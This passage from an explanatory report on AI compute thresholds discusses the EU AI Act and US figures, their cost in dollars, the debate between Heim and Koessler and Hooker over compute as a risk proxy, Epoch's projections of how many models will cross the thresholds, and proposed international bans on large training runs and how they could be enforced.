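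Later analysts used both Epoch's estimates for individual models and its growth rate for training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) used the estimates to identify GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as probably above the European threshold. They also argued from the growth rate that when compute quadruples every year, the exact method of measuring it matters little. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim and Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla, cite the 4–5x annual rate in their advice on the AI Act. These uses are evidence that Epoch's work influenced how experts interpreted the thresholds, but not that it determined the thresholds themselves.

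The Commission did publish a calculation for its 1e23 indicator. The AI Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, is general-purpose if its developer trained it on a large amount of data. For many language models, training compute is roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.3e23 FLOP. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters at 7.5e22 to 6.5e23 FLOP, with six of the eight above 1e23. Its draft had proposed a threshold of 1e22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission said it raised the threshold because several of the smaller models in its original sample came from academic or non-profit research and did not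 represent the models it wanted to cover.

### What the thresholds meant in money

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, converted the European and American figures into dollars in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He assumed that an H100 performs 2e15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, that developers achieve 40% of this speed, and that they pay $2 an hour per chip. One chip then performs 2.88e18 operations an hour, so a run of 1e26 takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failures, which gave $104 million for 1e26 and $10.4 million for 1e25.

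At 16-bit precision, which halves the speed of an H100, the estimated cost of the run would roughly double. The tenfold gap between the thresholds would remain, and Clark thought it would matter a great deal because very few companies had probably spent $100 million on one training run by early 2024, while many had spent more than $10 million, including, he guessed, the French company Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected when it drafted the law.

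### The case for compute as a first filter

The main defence of compute thresholds comes from Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on compute trends, and Leonie Koessler, his colleague at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They argue that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, then use tests of those models to decide which safeguards are necessary.

Compute suits the first task because it is related to capability and available early. As training compute rises, a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way, a pattern known as a scaling law. Lower error tends to bring greater ability, though not always smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored almost zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2e22 FLOP, when scores rose sharply. Critics reply that such jumps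 can result from how researchers score the tests. Either way, a regulator that relies on testing will learn of a dangerous ability only after training.

Outsiders can also check compute. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold, but uses the same methods, gets a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

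Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute is imperfectly linked to prediction error, as error is to capability and capability is to risk. The danger a model poses also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They therefore want the threshold to trigger notification, testing and a few precautions, which a developer could drop if tests showed they were unnecessary. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, although the number of users does not measure the harm a platform does.

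Both laws broadly fitted this design. The US order mainly required developers to report information. The EU law also requires them to reduce risks, but Heim and Koessler argue that regulators can match those measures to the results of model evaluations. They are less sure about separate thresholds for biology. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so a threshold low enough to include them could cover many developers.

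### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that compute is a poor and worsening guide to risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case for policymakers. Better data, new designs and refinement after initial training can all improve a model without a matching increase in compute. Risk also depends on what data a developer used and where people deploy the model. A fixed threshold could therefore subject harmless large models to scrutiny, miss dangerous small ones and encourage developers to find ways around it.

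Cohere supports the argument with small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. The comparison overstates the point because it uses parameters instead of compute. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above Falcon took about five times as much compute, not 22 times. Still, Meta trained a better model with about a fifth of the compute about seven months later, which is good evidence that the link between compute and capability shifts quickly.

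Heim and Koessler agree that the link shifts, but reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They argue that a crude measure is acceptable if exceeding the threshold leads only to further checks. They also doubt that there is a better measure at this stage, since capability tests require a trained model and the number of users is unknown before release. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article that urges care about using compute as a metric, accepts that regulators need clear criteria and that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty.

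This reply works well for large models that prove harmless, because their developers can ask for an exemption, but less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which a filter based on compute alone would miss. For these cases, the EU law separately lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the quality and size of the training data and the number of users.

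The Commission has to know about such a model before it can designate it, and a developer below 1e25 normally has no duty to notify. The 1e23 indicator helps because developers of general-purpose models generally have to keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request. But designation is likely to come after a model's capabilities have become apparent, so the EU would lose the early warning that made compute attractive.

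### Compute used after training

Thresholds based on training compute do not count the extra compute a model uses when it reasons for longer before answering. If the ratio from the board game Hex held for language models, a model trained with 1e24 FLOP could match one trained with 1e25 FLOP by using about 16 times as much compute on each problem. A developer could then stay well below the European threshold and still offer the performance of the models it was meant to cover.

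Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the link between initial training compute and capability had weakened, partly because of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. In 2024, Heim and Koessler had expected any such shift to happen gradually over a long period. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

Both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 include post-training compute in the total. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the initial training run, because later stages usually added around 1% to the total. The largest addition they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. As that share grows, the AI Act's method makes more sense, although it still leaves out the compute used to answer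 each question.

Heim and Koessler also suggested that regulators could set thresholds about an order of magnitude lower, as a safety margin for future post-training techniques. They doubted that such techniques would let a model skip several generations of scaling. A lower threshold would cover more reasoning models, but also many ordinary ones.

Regulators could instead monitor computing hardware. Answering one question takes far less compute than training a model, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use more compute on answers than it did on training. A company that runs long reasoning for many users therefore needs large clusters, which it can also use for training. The US reporting rule for clusters of 1e20 FLOP/s would have revealed some of that capacity, but it ended with the rest of the executive order, and Article 51 counts only training compute.

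## What continued growth does to a fixed threshold

If legislators set a threshold at ten times the compute of the largest existing model, developers reach it in 1.7 years when training compute grows 4x a year, and in 1.4 years at 5x. The actual thresholds left less room. GPT-4 was already above the EU's 1e25 FLOP threshold when negotiators agreed on it, and the American threshold of 1e26 was only five times GPT-4's compute. At 4x a year from GPT-4, developers would have reached 1e26 around May 2024. The first known model to do so, Grok-3, came nine months later but used 4.6 times the threshold. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok-3 was about 5x a year, so the trend held even though the projected crossing date was wrong.

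At 4x annual growth, a company that uses a tenth of the leader's compute crosses the threshold 1.7 years after the leader, and one that uses a hundredth crosses it after 3.3 years. Many more developers work at these smaller scales, so the number of crossings rises each year. This has already happened at 1e23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted two models above that level in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 more that had probably passed it. At 1e25 FLOP, the count rose from one in March 2023 to 33 on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025.

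### Epoch's projection of model counts

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extends such counts to 2030. The projection starts with the largest training run of each year, whose compute depends on hardware cost, computing speed per dollar and how long the run lasts. The median scenario assumes that this compute keeps growing at its historical rate of 4.6x a year. Epoch calculated that spending would have to rise about 3x a year to sustain that growth.

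Next, Epoch estimates the compute of all other models relative to the largest one. It starts with the distribution from 2010 to 2024, when a few models were close to the frontier and most were far below it. It adjusts this distribution so that the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows 11% a year. Finally, it assumes that the number of notable models released each year grows 18% annually, draws that many models at random from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

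The median result is about 10 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Two other scenarios vary spending, the number of models and how many of them are near the frontier.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
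| Models within tenfold of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster stops growing once companies finish the clusters already under construction, and the count still reaches 61. By 2030, a run of 1e26 FLOP would no longer be exceptional, so the count depends more on how many models developers release than on the size of the largest. Raising the threshold to 1e27 would delay the rise by about a year, but the count would then climb in the same way and pass 100 by 2030.

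Epoch tested the method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five models across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. Both tests extrapolated training compute directly, so they support the general method but do not check the assumptions about spending.

The projection covers only models that would qualify for Epoch's notable list, and it counts a base model and its refined versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on it, are a single entry. Both choices lower the count. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 1e23 FLOP, but fewer than half were notable. Epoch warns that for thresholds two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the true number of models could be at least four times its projection. In the median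 scenario, 1e26 FLOP will be about that far below the frontier in 2030, so the number of models above it could approach a thousand. The projection also leaves out algorithmic progress and the possibility that developers will keep models small to avoid regulation.

Epoch's database is not yet enough to confirm or refute the projection, which implies nearly 30 models above 1e26 by December 2026. The mid-2025 list had only two models with estimates above 1e26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 later became the third. But eight of the 33 models on the list have no numerical estimate, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is labeled "speculative", so it could be off by a factor of 30 according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The database has since grown to more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, but adding models does not supply the compute figures that developers keep secret.

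The assumed growth in the number of models is easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch's data, found that releases of notable models fell in every major region in 2025, whereas Epoch had assumed 18% growth. But the United States, China and South Korea alone released 85, close to the 88 that Epoch's trend gave for that year with models lacking compute estimates included. The two counts may treat new versions of a model differently. Totals for recent years also tend to rise later, because a model can take years to gather the citations that make it notable.

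### Thresholds that move with the largest run

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a similar forecast with a different method. They projected the total compute used for AI, assuming growth of about 4.1x a year, and assigned 30–40% of it to training models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expect 165 models above 1e25 FLOP (90% confidence interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 1e26 (45 to 148). Epoch's median forecast reaches 80 models above 1e26 about a year earlier. The similarity only modestly supports either forecast, since both rely on Epoch's database of notable models.

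Kumar and Manning also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Their median forecast for this group stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35. The cut-off rises with the largest run, so the count depends mainly on how evenly the available compute is spread among developers. A regulator using such a rule could plan for a roughly constant workload.

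A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run is hard to apply because the regulator has to know how large that run is. A tenth of the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's summary, is 5e25 FLOP. If the largest run had kept to the 4x trend until September 2026, a tenth of it would have been 2.6e26 FLOP, about five times as much. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, add that leading companies could time their disclosures to shift the threshold, and that smaller developers would struggle to plan around a number that others control. They suggest that regulators could follow the overall growth trend instead of a single model, which would make the rule harder to manipulate but dependent on estimates like Epoch's.

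### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

A threshold meant to follow the frontier has to rise. If it starts at 1e25 FLOP in December 2023 and grows 4x a year, it reaches 6.4e26 FLOP by December 2026. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability has to fall, because better algorithms reach that level with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in a 2024 study of language models that the compute needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, the threshold falls 23-fold over the same three years, to 4.4e23 FLOP, which is about 1,450 times lower than the threshold that follows the frontier.

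The lower figure is very uncertain. Epoch's 2025 projection cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.8x to 5.3x a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3x to 60x.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold in December 2026 for the capability of 1e25 FLOP in December 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1.8x | 1.7e24 |
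| 2.8x (halving every eight months) | 4.4e23 |
| 5.3x | 6.7e22 |
| 60x | 4.6e19 |

A single H100 could perform 4.6e19 operations in about 32 hours at 40% utilisation. It seems implausible that anyone could train a GPT-4-class model that way, so the highest estimate probably does not hold for the whole three years. Even without that estimate, the possible thresholds span a factor of 25.

The AI Act's wording favours raising the threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also says the 1e26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. The argument for lowering the threshold is that a model that can help someone carry out an attack does not become harmless when a better model appears. It may become less dangerous if people have had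 time to build defences, but that has to be shown for each risk.

Lowering the threshold to 4.4e23 FLOP would also change whom the law covers, since that is only about four times the Commission's 1e23 indicator for general-purpose models. Duties meant for a few leading companies would apply to hundreds of models, many of them old or unremarkable. That is a strong practical reason for the threshold to follow the frontier, but abilities that once brought a model under scrutiny will then spread to models that no longer face it.

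### The advice to the European Commission

The Joint Research Centre study contains the clearest use of Epoch's 4–5x growth rate in policy advice. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP, because the lower threshold would include too many models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a limited staff could evaluate properly.

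The proposed tenfold increase almost exactly matches growth of 4x a year between December 2023 and August 2025. It would therefore have restored the threshold's original position relative to the frontier, but the threshold would soon have needed raising again. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and advise regulators to allow for training compute doubling between reviews. They also suggest publishing expected future thresholds, so that a rule change does not surprise a company during a training run of two to six months.

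Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort. When older capabilities become available with less compute, they prefer that regulators use other tools, such as the Commission's power to designate individual models. This advice assumes that training compute is growing faster than algorithms are improving, but they acknowledge that the measurements are uncertain. The range Epoch cites for algorithmic improvement, 1.8x to 5.3x, overlaps with its 4–5x estimate for compute growth. If algorithms improved faster, Erben and colleagues write, the threshold might have to come down, perhaps with a cut-off date to exempt older models.

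Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds could also fail altogether if developers stopped training larger base models and only improved existing ones with post-training that uses little compute. No threshold would then separate the most advanced models from the rest. The researchers saw no sign of this in 2025, though GPT-5 was a partial case.

Their forecast gives a regulator little idea of its future workload. Across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, the number of models above 1e25 ranges from 25 to 2,007, a factor of 80, which is too wide a range for a regulator to hire for. But this uncertainty is also a reason for frequent reviews, because the regulator could adjust the threshold as it learned how many models were crossing it. Erben and colleagues recommend reviews at fixed intervals in their summary, while a later chapter leans towards continuous assessment by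 a permanent expert body, which could react faster but would make the rules less predictable.

### What the EU has done

The EU has kept its threshold at 1e25. The Council and Parliament amended the AI Act on 29 May 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The consolidated law of July 2026 still has that figure, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a September paper on AI governance, lists it as in force.

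The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Article 51(3) lets it do so through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers granted by the law. But as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, the article contains no formula for automatic adjustment, so the threshold stays fixed until the Commission acts. At 4x a year, the compute frontier it was meant to track has grown 64-fold since December 2023.

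The Commission has few staff to evaluate the models above the threshold. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff in July 2026. Epoch counted about two new models a month above 1e25 FLOP during 2024. At that rate, the unit would have 1.5 people for each model released in a year, even if it ignored all older models. With the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues considered, it would have roughly two to four people per model. The actual workload may be lighter than Epoch's count suggests, since some developers do not offer their models in the EU.

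A higher threshold would not solve the problem of checking what companies report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a compute estimate based on hardware with one based on model size and data. These estimates can differ by a factor of two even when a company reports honestly, so the comparison would catch only large discrepancies.

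### Limits that forbid training

When crossing a threshold only leads to scrutiny, a badly placed threshold wastes effort or misses some models. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would instead ban training above a certain amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that give specific limits. Two would ban runs above 1e27 FLOP and require a licence from 1e25. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban above 1e25. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban above 1e24 and monitoring of every run above 1e22, a level that 16 H100s reach in about a week.

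Growth in frontier compute affects such a ban mostly before it starts. Once all developers obey the ban, the largest run stops growing and no new models exceed the limit. But the longer governments wait to impose it, the more existing activity a given limit would outlaw. Between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025. The 4x trend passed even 1e27 around January 2026, although that limit was above every known run when its supporters proposed it.

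Algorithmic progress is the larger problem. A ban is meant to keep a certain capability out of reach, and better algorithms reach that capability with less compute, so the limit can only go down. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 (3e24 FLOP), partly as a buffer against better algorithms. If efficiency improved 3x a year, a run at the limit would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient algorithms and provides for monitoring smaller runs to decide when to change the limits. The ban itself could also slow algorithmic progress, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need compute to develop and test new methods.

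Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that regulators must be able to revise a limit quickly, and cite the Commission's delegated acts as a model. The EU's record on this is not encouraging, but a treaty body responsible for a ban would have a stronger reason to act than an office that oversees reporting.

Lower limits are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their large cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take almost eight years to complete a run of 1e27 FLOP, so a secret site that broke the highest proposed limit would probably have to be large enough to see. But 1,000 H100s could perform 1e24 FLOP in a month. Inspectors would have to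 find such a site through sales records, informants or chip tracking, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million existing AI chips would remain untraced.
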